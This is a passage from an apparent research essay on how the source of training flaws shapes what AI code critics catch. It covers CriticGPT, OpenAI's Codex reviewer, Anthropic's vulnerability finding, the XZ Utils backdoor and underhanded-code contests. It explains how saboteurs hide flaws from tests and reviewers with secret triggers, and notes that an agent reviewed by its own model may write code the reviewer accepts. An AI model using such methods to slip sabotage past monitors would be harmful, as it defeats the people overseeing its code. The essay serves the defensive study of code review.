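Real outcomes are also noisy labels. A user may delete good code because the plan has changed, or rewrite part of it before merging. An unnoticed security hole can survive as well as sound code. Training a critic on whether code survives may teach it more about what users want, but wouldn't necessarily teach it to find latent defects.

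### The experiment still missing

None of these studies trained two critics that differed only in the source of the flaws in their training data and then tested both on each kind of flaw. Related studies often measure only the intended improvement. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, and only 70 of them measured any kind of quality besides the one they targeted.

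The missing experiment could start with many programs that one model wrote for the same set of projects. Researchers would run the existing tests on every program, then look for other flaws in all of them, including the ones that passed, by timing the code, attacking it and asking maintainers to review it. They would then know which of the flaws they found had been revealed by the original tests.

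Researchers could then train two copies of the same critic, one on flaws that the tests revealed and the other on a random sample of all the flaws found. Both would get the same number of flawed programs, the same clean programs and the same amount of training. A third copy would get no further training, to show how well the critic could already find flaws.

Researchers would check the clean programs carefully so that neither critic was trained on slow code labelled as good. They could measure the effect of such wrong labels separately by training a third critic on the flaws that tests revealed, with every passing program marked clean. The theory of positive-unlabelled data predicts that this third critic would do worst.

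Another copy could learn only from functional flaws that the original tests missed. If it was better than the critic trained on failed tests at finding hidden functional flaws, but no better at finding slow or insecure code, that would suggest that a flaw's type and its visibility to tests both matter. A copy trained on inserted bugs, like those used for CriticGPT, would show whether realism also matters.

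All the critics would then judge new programs that had passed their original tests. The researchers would report separate results for functional errors, slow code, security holes, poor maintainability and sabotage. Each flawed program would have a corrected version, so that a critic couldn't get a good score by objecting to everything. The researchers would need a fairly large number of programs with each kind of flaw. For example, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a critic that catches 60% of slow programs from one that catches 50%, they would need about 390 slow programs for each critic, or probably fewer if both critics judged the same ones.

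The final labels should also come from different people or tools than the training labels. Otherwise, the broadly trained critic might score higher by learning its labellers' habits. Kadam found a similar problem when testing a method that repeatedly revised code to satisfy a static analyser, which checks for problems without running the program. The method's only clear advantage over generating several programs and choosing the best was on the analyser's own count of issues.

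Researchers should ask each critic both a general question, such as whether the code is acceptable, and a specific one, such as whether it is needlessly slow. If a critic gets only the general question wrong, its users could ask a more specific one, but a critic that gets both wrong would need different training.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is a precedent for this kind of experiment, using models that write code. It compares two groups of models to isolate the effect of wrong programs that a test suite accepts. The researchers trained five models in each group, committed to their main analyses before collecting the relevant data, and evaluated both groups with the same larger set of tests. They point out that the suite's errors don't average out like random noise, because it rewards the same wrong program every time.

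Comparing the critic trained on failed tests with the untrained copy would show how the training affected its ability to find security holes. If it found fewer than the untrained copy, it would have learned to overlook them. If it found about as many, the training would have taught it nothing about security. If it found more, but fewer than the broadly trained critic, practice on visible bugs would have helped it find hidden ones, but not as much as training that included examples of them.

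## Critics trained with inserted bugs and reviewers in daily use

People can also teach a critic what is wrong with a piece of code, so a flaw can count even if no test fails. OpenAI did this in 2024 with CriticGPT and has since put a more capable reviewer into daily use.

### How contractors trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT is still useful evidence because none of the bugs inserted for its training had to make a test fail. However, it is an old GPT-4 model that read short pieces of Python and could not look at the rest of a project.

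McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Each contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the modified code. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

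It helped a great deal that the contractors knew where the bug was. When they ranked critiques of code without inserted bugs, they often disagreed about which was better, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse. This is a drawback of doing without tests, which at least give the same result every time.

Inserting bugs by hand also introduces selection bias. A flaw gets into the dataset only if a contractor thinks of it, can add it with an edit and can explain it. The contractors also had instructions to prefer critiques without nitpicks, so even a true remark about a confusing name could have lowered a critique's rank.

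### What CriticGPT found outside its training data

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on natural errors, using programming answers that a contractor had already scored low, pointing out a clear problem. Other contractors compared critiques of these answers without knowing who had written each critique. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

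So a critic trained mostly on inserted bugs was useful on mistakes that models really make. But somebody had already noticed every mistake in this set. Preferences also don't measure how many bugs a critic found. CriticGPT raised trivial or imaginary problems much more often than people did, but its critiques could still be preferred for being more thorough.

The team also ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, since the 24% seems to cover only answers it had flagged,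 and reading a critique may make people harsher. CriticGPT still found hundreds of real errors in tasks unlike those it had trained on.

That is good evidence that practice at finding flaws can carry over to new subjects. It is much weaker evidence about new kinds of flaw in code, because McAleese and colleagues did not report separate results for functional errors, slow code, security holes and poor maintainability.

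One published example of CriticGPT's reviews involves a dormant security hole. A function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. A path such as "/safedir-private/passwords" also begins with them, so the function would open that file too. A test that tried one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder would pass. CriticGPT spotted the problem and suggested a safer check, although it overstated the seriousness of other issues in the same code. One example isn't enough to tell how often it would catch such holes.

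An appendix to the paper has more direct evidence for the worry about skewed training data. CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural errors. McAleese and colleagues write that it "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the inserted bugs. This is close to what we would expect from the argument about execution-mined datasets, though here the skew came from contractors' choices rather than from tests. The paper doesn't list the omitted types or report how often CriticGPT missed them.

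CriticGPT may have been able to recognise some of the errors it left out. A search procedure that made it comment on more passages and then picked the best critique improved its results on both inserted and natural bugs. CriticGPT also did better on natural errors than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Training on narrow data therefore seems to have made it a better critic overall, while causing it to miss some kinds of error.

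A related experiment suggests that asking a model only for a verdict can understate what it is able to find. The researchers trained separate models to classify whether someone had tampered with a program. They took the 10% of cases in which the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. Critics that wrote out their objections still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of those cases. A reward model that returns a single score may have the same weakness.

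CriticGPT's training did not help much with failures defined by tests, either. For each of a set of very hard contest problems, McAleese and colleagues paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference, though the problems may have been too hard for it.

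### The Codex reviewer

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described a reviewer that works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Further training for code review improved it. Their account doesn't describe the bugs used in that training, so the results can't show what a critic learns from a particular kind of dataset.

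By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

The difference may have arisen because the comments on Codex's code were wrong more often, or because people took less trouble over code they hadn't written. In a separate test, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code, whatever its reasoning budget, which suggests a real weakness. Trębacz explained in a talk that the reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model, so the agent may write code that the reviewer tends to accept.

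None of these percentages measures how many flaws the reviewer missed. An author might ignore a correct warning about an unlikely attack, or change harmless code to satisfy the reviewer. And 64% of Codex's pull requests got no comment, which could mean they were fine or the reviewer overlooked something. OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, which is encouraging. But a bug is fixed only if somebody notices it, so a security hole could go uncounted for years.

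### Known problems and confident comments

The set of known problems that OpenAI used to measure recall also has a strong selection bias. Trębacz and colleagues built it from comments that an earlier review model had made and a person had verified. It therefore included only flaws that the earlier model could find and a person could recognise, so missing any other kind did not lower a new reviewer's measured recall.

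The test also can't measure new discoveries. If the reviewer objects to something that isn't on the list, a person has to work out whether the objection is right, which can be very difficult. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge the comments, but Trębacz said in the talk that even they struggled with code they didn't maintain. Trębacz sometimes dismissed a comment about code Trębacz had written, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right. A less patient engineer would have recorded the comment as a false alarm. Subtle flaws are probably the most likely to be lost this way.

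OpenAI also tuned the reviewer for precision, on the grounds that programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Some examples with invented numbers show how this applies to different flaws. In each, a false alarm wastes ten minutes on top of the time spent checking the comment. Suppose the reviewer has made a program crash. The bug has a 95% chance of being real, fixing it now saves 60 minutes, and checking the comment takes two. On average, the comment saves 54.5 minutes. Now suppose the reviewer suspects a security hole that has a 30% chance of being real and takes an hour to check. If fixing the hole now would save ten hours later, the comment saves 113 minutes on average. If it would save only 100 minutes, the comment loses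 37 minutes on average, and the reviewer should not post it.

The formula can therefore favour hidden flaws, but only if the reviewer correctly guesses how much harm they could do later. Observable failures have an advantage because they make the reviewer more certain and its comments quicker to check. A reviewer told to report only serious bugs it is sure about, one of the settings OpenAI tried, would leave out the suspected hole however much harm it could do.

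Maintainability is likely to suffer too. Trębacz and colleagues say that a correct comment about style can do more harm than good, and give the example of a typo in a code comment in a private research notebook. But most of the problems human reviewers find concern maintainability. An automated reviewer tuned to avoid small complaints might say little about messy code even if it had learned to recognise it perfectly, so its silence would be weak evidence of a gap in its training data.

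This balance is adjustable. A project can give the Codex reviewer its own written guidelines, and OpenAI accepts many more false alarms from the automated checks it uses while training coding models, because no programmer has to read them. OpenAI now also offers a separate Security Review, according to its *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*. Asking specifically about security may lead the reviewer to use knowledge that it leaves unused in a general review, as the security reminder did for the coding models that Wu and colleagues tested.

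More recent work has also tried to broaden the evaluation sets. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's benchmark for AI reviewers, which uses a representative range of pull requests and takes its list of known problems from more than one source. Combining sources should help where one includes flaws that another misses, but the list would still omit any flaw that is in none of them.

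### Old security flaws that general models found

Recent security research is a good reason to doubt that AI critics will miss dormant flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models, especially Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities in important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws that had survived for decades, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

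Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mark parts that belong to no slice. Normal videos have only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can make a frame with 65,536, so one real slice has the same number as the marker. FFmpeg then writes outside the memory it should be using and crashes.

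The underlying mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily with fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes, but neither the fuzzers nor human reviewers had found the bug. Its reveal probability under normal testing must have been tiny. Running more of the code doesn't always expose such bugs. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who reported more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in February 2026, describe one in a GIF library that could go unnoticed even if tests had run every line and taken every branch.

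Carlini, Cheng and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic did not train it specifically for this task. A model can therefore learn to find flaws that tests had missed for years, even without a special dataset of such flaws. This is a stronger objection to the claim that critics will miss security holes than anything in the training experiments.

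The Mythos Preview results are only a partial answer, because the model was not a critic trained to agree with test results. The researchers also asked it directly to find a security vulnerability and let it try many times. Searching OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. A reviewer that handles 100,000 pull requests a day can't put that much effort into each one. It is also unclear how many flaws the model missed.

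### How Anthropic confirmed the flaws

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
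| Known to have been fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. This rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious. The 94.2% also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a much less favourable analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity found that, of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 had been reported and were still waiting, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, had reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

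The curl result and the 94.2% don't necessarily conflict. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) connects the curl reports with OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends a model's findings to maintainers who have signed up. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), no person reviews these findings first. So human review seems to remove many false alarms, at least for a project like curl.

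The low number of fixes is weak evidence about whether the flaws are real. Maintainers are short of time, and the PROBE study found that they leave many valid bugs unfixed for years. The count is also incomplete. Anthropic's summary gives 629 fixes while its ledger marks 217, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

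How Anthropic decided that a flaw was real matters more for bug datasets. According to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, the model reads the code to identify possible flaws, then runs the program to check them. If it confirms a flaw, it writes a report with steps to reproduce it and an exploit that demonstrates it. The outside firms then reproduce the flaw themselves. A flaw that nobody can demonstrate by running the program is therefore unlikely to be confirmed.

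The selection is strongest when the demonstration is a crash. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues concentrated on memory errors because a tool can detect them automatically while the program runs, "unlike logic errors where the program remains functional". The later team had seen no false alarms from such a tool in FFmpeg. People training a critic would want labels this accurate, but a dataset made from them would be another bug dataset mined by running code. It would differ mainly in that the failing inputs would come from a model looking for attacks instead of from the project's own tests.

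Anthropic's later findings are more varied. Its dashboard lists 95 public entries from the CVE catalogue, the standard register of known vulnerabilities. Judging by their descriptions, 66 are memory errors, but 25 are flaws such as missing permission checks, openings for attackers to insert database commands, and acceptance of forged certificates. In these cases the program can keep running normally. The method of confirmation is only one reason for the large share of memory errors. Much critical software is also written in languages that allow them, and the researchers had experience with them.

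One of the 25 is in wolfSSL, a library that helps devices check whether a website is genuine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge a certificate and set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The test oracle is whether the library accepts the forged certificate, so nothing has to crash. An exploit can therefore make a silent flaw observable if someone can specify what an attacker must not be able to do.

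That doesn't help much with slow or messy code, because an ordinary slowdown or a messy module gives an attacker nothing to exploit. Of the 95 entries, the closest to a performance bug is one that lets an attacker trap the network program dnsmasq in an endless loop.

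## Deliberately hidden flaws

The old flaws that Anthropic's models found in FFmpeg and OpenBSD appear to have been accidents that happened to escape testing. A saboteur who knows which tests will be run can deliberately choose a flaw that those tests won't reveal.

### Choosing a reveal probability

Nobody chooses the reveal probability of an accidental flaw. Programmers make mistakes both in code that runs every time and in code that almost never runs, so tests catch at least a few mistakes of most kinds, and a larger collection will contain more. The thousand-flaw example treated sabotage the same way, with a reveal probability of 0.02, so ten times as many programs would yield about ten pieces of sabotage instead of one.

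That assumed one saboteur in fifty slips up, which was generous. A careful saboteur can run the project's tests before submitting the code and revise it until they all pass. If the pipeline then runs the same tests, it will catch nothing.

Secret tests with random inputs would help against some saboteurs, but not against one who makes the harmful behaviour appear only when the input is a secret value. If that value is one of the 18 billion billion possible 64-bit numbers, a billion random tests have about a one in 18 billion chance of including it. A pipeline that tested a million sabotaged programs this way would still almost certainly catch none of them. A dataset of flaws caught by tests could therefore be very large and still contain almost no sabotage of this kind.

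*Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) points out that a saboteur's code must do a specific wrong thing while appearing to do the right one. The code must also keep doing its ordinary job, and any side effect could reveal the sabotage.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools that many basic parts of Linux systems use. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) suggests that XZ Utils appealed to attackers partly because it had a single developer and a small community.

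*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, describes how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of the project. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and spent more than two years as a diligent contributor. Other accounts, probably fake, complained to Collin about slow progress and pressed for a new maintainer. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

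On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of the compression software XZ Utils, which contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, indirectly loads part of XZ Utils. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) that anyone with a particular secret key could use the backdoor to run commands on such a machine without logging in.

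Andres Freund, a developer who was benchmarking changes to the database PostgreSQL, reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly the next day. Freund had been trying to reduce background activity on the computer to get cleaner measurements. In a comment on *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Freund recalls seeing that the login program was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts were failing immediately because of wrong usernames. Freund found that the program was spending the time in code from XZ Utils, and then remembered an odd warning a few weeks earlier from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund wrote that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences".

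Freund's public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), shows that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it.

### Why ordinary testing had missed it

Ordinary logins still seemed to work, but more slowly. The backdoor opened only for someone with the attacker's key, which no tester had, so tests that compared actual results with expected ones had essentially no chance of revealing it.

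Google's OSS-Fuzz service was also testing XZ Utils continuously with random inputs. In July 2023, Jia Tan asked the service to turn off a feature that the backdoor would later need. Lins and colleagues say the feature really was incompatible with the service. An automated check marked the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact for the project, and it was merged soon after.

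I doubt that fuzzing would otherwise have caught the backdoor. According to Freund, the malicious script added it only when someone built an installation package for Debian, Red Hat or a similar system, which a fuzzing service has no reason to do. Random inputs wouldn't have included the attacker's key either.

A critic that reviewed every change in xz's public repository would not have seen the code needed to trigger the backdoor. Most of the backdoor was in two files that looked like test data, but Collin explains in *xz backdoor* (2024) that the triggering code was never in the repository. Jia Tan included it only in the archives that Linux distributions download to build their packages.

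The same release also contained a bug that seems to have been accidental. Users of Gentoo, another version of Linux, started seeing crashes on the day it came out. Cox's timeline attributes these to a bug in the new feature, since Gentoo's login program didn't load XZ Utils and so didn't have the backdoor. By contrast, the backdoor was in the release for 33 days before Freund reported it.

The backdoor caused some observable failures. Valgrind errors began appearing in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Richard W.M. Jones, who was packaging the software for Fedora, also saw a failure and reported it to Jia Tan, according to a message that Chris Adams quoted on the Fedora developers' mailing list. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection, and then altered the hidden files to remove the real cause. Version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, still contained the backdoor.

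A mining pipeline that ran Valgrind could have recorded this failure as an ordinary memory bug. If its builders then treated each bug's repaired version as clean code, they would have labelled 5.6.1 clean. A critic trained on that dataset would have learned to approve the version that hid the sabotage better.

The delay and the memory errors were side effects of the attack, and a test that checks only returned values would have missed both. Recording running time and memory use can therefore help catch sabotage as well as slow code. But the attacker removed the memory errors within days of hearing about them, and might have removed the delay too if anyone had complained.

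### Harmful code that looks innocent

The Underhanded C Contest is a useful source of deliberate flaws because entrants explain what they did. Scott Craver, a computer security professor at Binghamton University, started it in 2005. According to its *About* page, entrants write code that looks clear and innocent but does something harmful.

The idea for the Underhanded C Contest came from a 2004 competition, the Obfuscated V Contest, for programs that miscount votes. The contest's *FAQ* describes Craver's surprise that a very short program could fail on only one day, "so that the bug isn't noticed in testing". Tests run on any other day would not reveal the bug, no matter how many there were.

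Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest had to write a program for nuclear inspectors that compares radiation readings from a warhead with a reference. The program had to reject readings that didn't match, except under special conditions that the country under inspection could arrange. The rules offered more points if those conditions "rarely happen by accident". The flaw should therefore have a reveal probability near zero for a tester but be easy for the attacker to trigger.

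A hidden flaw doesn't need a rare trigger, however. The Underhanded C Contest's 2008 challenge was to write a program that blacks out parts of an image without destroying the information in them. The winning 55-line program produced a picture that looked properly blacked out, but the file still recorded which hidden pixels had been bright. The leak occurred on every run, so a tester could have exposed it with any suitable image, but only by examining the file instead of the picture.

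Even people trying to hide a flaw often have the same ideas. Craver's *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016) reports that about a third of the more than 40 entries used the same trick. Most of these entries didn't make the shortlist, for reasons such as contrived conditions or an oversight that would worry an experienced programmer.

Craver's contest published mainly its best entries, whereas the 2004 contest published every program it judged. Wheeler, of the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, studied 40 of the 2004 programs and chose five simple safeguards, such as compiler warnings and a ban on names that look like numbers. These caught 30 programs. They should have caught another, but missed it because of an apparent compiler fault. Of the nine they could not detect, six looked suspicious and three did not.

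Four of the five safeguards don't involve running the program, which is encouraging for critics that read code. But Wheeler chose the safeguards after studying the programs and didn't test them on honest code, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. The contestants also had no reason to prepare for these checks. Some of the programs were easier to catch than a real backdoor would be, because they gave wrong answers on any date and good tests could have exposed them.

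Finding the flaws by eye was harder. Wheeler knew that every program was malicious and had the organisers' explanations, but four of those explanations were wrong, misleading or attached to a program with no attack in it. Wheeler found the task easier with practice and suggests training reviewers on samples of malicious code. The programs were in order from hardest to easiest, though, which could also explain the improvement.

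### How much a critic could learn from accidents

Training on ordinary bugs might still help a critic catch sabotage, because saboteurs have a good reason to imitate ordinary bugs. A flaw that looks like a mistake protects its author if somebody finds it. Linus Åkesson, who won the 2015 contest, writes in *Faking Fissile Material* that the hidden behaviour should be something that "can plausibly be explained away as a bug".

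Real attackers have also disguised sabotage as ordinary mistakes. Wheeler recounts that in 2003 somebody tried to sabotage the Linux kernel with a one-character change that programmers often make by accident. Jia Tan put a small typo into a check for a security feature, which made XZ Utils always treat the feature as unavailable. A critic that is good at spotting typos could object to either change without detecting that the author meant harm.

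The typos in an execution-mined dataset are ones that made something fail. The typo in XZ Utils left the program without a protection, but a program can pass all its tests without that protection. A critic trained on such a dataset might learn to recognise the mistake wherever it appears, or only where it is likely to cause a crash.

A critic can also compare code with its stated purpose, which doesn't require guessing the author's motives. A program that only adds up votes has little reason to check the date. The XZ Utils files were supposed to be test data, but Freund noticed that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used them. In the 2015 contest, the judges were suspicious of an entry that copied its data into a complicated structure when a simple loop would have been enough. General models have found dormant vulnerabilities when asked to look for them, so they may also be able to compare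 code with its purpose.

Honest code also contains many oddities, and a critic that objected to all of them would raise too many false alarms to be useful. Cox points out that release archives often contain extra build files that aren't in the repository, so the malicious one was not suspicious by itself. The backdoor also relied on a feature with a believable purpose, making the software faster. In some subjects, a reader needs a lot of expertise to notice a mismatch. Wheeler notes that many winners of a similar contest for cryptography exploited highly technical weaknesses, and concludes that specialists should review such code.

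However good the critic is, it is also limited if the author can consult it in advance, because the author can then prepare for it like any other test.

### What a few known cases can establish

Passing tests does not rule out sabotage. In the XZ Utils case, a deliberate flaw passed ordinary testing and got into the official release of important software. The contests show that people can hide harmful behaviour even in short, readable programs.

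The XZ Utils attack is very weak evidence of how common sabotage is. Cox's timeline describes it as apparently the first serious attack of its kind known in widely used open-source software. Nobody knows what share of such attacks people discover. One known case suggests about two in total if they discover half, but about a hundred if they discover one in a hundred.

The known cases are also likely to be unrepresentative, because somebody had to notice them. The XZ Utils backdoor was discovered because it slowed down logins on a computer whose user was measuring performance. A similar backdoor without the delay might still be unknown. Because of this same selection bias, a critic trained on discovered backdoors could learn the habits of saboteurs who made noticeable mistakes.

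Contest entries avoid part of this problem because their authors reveal the flaws themselves. But the entries are small programs written by volunteers, and the judges knew that every one contained something harmful. In practice, a reviewer has to find the rare malicious change among thousands of honest ones.

None of this shows how well a critic trained on test failures would find deliberately hidden flaws. Testing a current model on the XZ Utils code wouldn't show this either, because its training data probably includes many articles explaining the attack. The winning contest entries are also online with explanations. A fair test would need sabotage that isn't described in the critic's training data, mixed with unsabotaged versions of the same code.

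## Attempts to label the flaws that ordinary tests miss

A pipeline that collects bugs by running code can also check for flaws that the project's own tests miss. It can run extra tests, use tools that monitor a program's memory or running time, or scan the code for known dangers. These methods all find some of those flaws, but they also produce false alarms, which cause sound code to be labeled as faulty in the dataset.

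### More tests of the same kind

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) showed early on how much a small test suite can miss. It introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs by prompting a language model and altering existing inputs. Adding these inputs to HumanEval, a popular set of short programming problems, exposed a lot of wrong code that had passed the original tests.

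Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, did something similar for the real repositories in SWE-bench Verified. Thirty coding agents had written 11,041 patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and the paper's stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). In one task, Django had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that did not convert other values to text had passed.

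Running more of the code accounted for little of the improvement. Tests that a model wrote from the task and its official fix caught at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for related lines that nothing had run yet raised this to 198. The researchers then had a model invent wrong fixes that passed the original tests, and wrote further tests to catch the ones that still got through, which raised the number to 251. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) applied a similar method to small defects inserted by a tool. A model was given a list of the defects its first tests had missed, and its new tests caught an average of 78% of them.

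Tests can also miss flaws in code that depends on the function they check. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task where the tests check a function that makes text safe to display, but never run the URL-handling code that depends on it. A patch can pass these tests by fixing the function, even if the URL-handling code is still broken. Yu and colleagues looked for untested lines only within the function or class that a patch changed, so their method could also miss this kind of flaw.

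Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where a new test required some detail of the official fix and so could reject a valid alternative. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding those tasks would still leave 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

The flaws that the stronger tests found were functional. Of 100 rejected patches examined, 47 had faulty logic, 35 were incomplete fixes, and most of the rest mishandled types or boundary values. The stronger tests rejected a fifth of the patches they checked, whereas METR's maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed their tests. The two studies used different patches, but we would expect a gap if many of the maintainers' complaints were about code quality.

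### Rules instead of expected answers

Writing an ordinary test requires knowing the right answer for each input, but a property-based test requires only a general rule. For the online shop, one rule could be that rearranging the items in an order never changes the delivery charge. The faulty code leaves out the last item, so rearranging a member's order can change the charge and break the rule.

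People used to find such rules hard to write, but language models can now write them in large numbers. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read 933 modules from 100 Python packages, write rules for them and investigate any failures. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers excluded the fifth that looked least convincing and checked 50 of the rest. They judged that 56% of these described real bugs, and that 32% described real bugs worth reporting. They estimated the cost at about $10 per real bug.

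Many false alarms were about behavior the programmers had intended. For example, the agent found that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was deliberate, because the function supports more than one calendar, though they agreed it was confusing.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried the same kind of agent on ten programs, including databases and compilers. Only 9 of the 30 failures they sampled were real bugs, but these were raw failures, whereas Maaz and colleagues had sampled reports that the agent had already screened. After a separate search with more screening, Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs to maintainers, who had rejected only three but had not yet answered 68.

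Of those 180 bugs, 156 produced wrong results and only 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. Property-based testing can therefore find many silent functional flaws that a pipeline looking only for crashes would miss. However, it found very few of the maintainers' bugs in the PROBE study.

A rule is also hard to check if the program doesn't show the relevant behaviour. The manual for cronie, which runs jobs at set times, explains which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs. But cronie's output doesn't show how it has read a particular line. One test, which few testers would think of, got around this by writing 1,000 settings, the most that cronie allows, and then adding the line in question. An error meant that cronie had read the line as a setting, which exceeded the limit.

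Where the rules come from affects which bugs they find. A rule based on the code itself can't expose a mistake that the code makes consistently. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared rules based on the code with rules that an agent first drew from the written requirements. Across 25 applications built by AI, the two methods together found 169 likely bugs, but both methods caught only 70 of them. The bugs found only through the requirements were more often faulty calculations or steps in the wrong order, while those found only through the code were more often failures to handle strange input. A dataset built with either method alone would therefore be biased toward the kinds of bugs that method finds.

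Shukla and colleagues report few false alarms. An AI reviewer linked 193 of 204 failing tests from the requirements method to a bug, and 186 of 193 from the other method. But the reviewer was the same model that had written the tests, so it may have made the same mistakes in both tasks. New applications also probably contain more bugs than the mature programs that Naziri and colleagues tested, so a larger share of failing tests would point to real bugs.

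### How often a generated test is wrong

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) generated tests for short Python functions with reference solutions and counted a test as wrong if the reference solution failed it. A pipeline searching for unknown bugs has no reference solution, so Dong tried to filter out wrong tests by agreement. When a program failed a generated test, the system independently generated more tests and checked whether the program failed those too.

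Before running the study, Dong set a limit of 2% on the share of retained failures that could come from wrong tests. The actual share was 12.2% when most of the further attempts had to agree, and 14.9% when only one had to. A simpler filter that needed no further attempts did about as well, at 12.8%. Agreement probably helps little when a model misreads a task the same way each time.

The problem may be worse for code that has already passed its ordinary tests, which is the code for which a wider dataset most needs extra tests. For this code, wrong tests produced 6 of the 33 failures retained under the stricter rule and 10 of the 43 retained under the looser one. The numbers are small, and Dong had not planned this analysis. But perhaps one in five of the failures that the extra tests supplied could train a critic to reject correct code.

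Dong also had AI auditors read programs that passed their visible tests but failed a hidden suite. The first three auditors never flagged 57 of these programs. For 44 of the 57, two AI raters agreed that the task description did not make clear what the program should have done. Labelling these programs as buggy would train a critic to guess the preferences of whoever wrote the hidden tests.

### Watching memory

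AddressSanitizer detects memory errors in a running program. It adds a check to each memory access, puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory, and delays the reuse of memory that the program has released. It can detect errors that don't make the program crash or give a wrong answer, so it finds some dormant security holes.

AddressSanitizer's labels are unusually reliable. In *Tech-ASan* (2025), it raised no false alarms on the sound programs in a standard test collection, while a rival tool raised 120. But it misses memory accesses that jump over a forbidden zone, and it can miss the use of freed memory once that memory has been reallocated. *LiteRSan* (2025) describes both gaps and adds that the tool typically makes programs two to three times slower.

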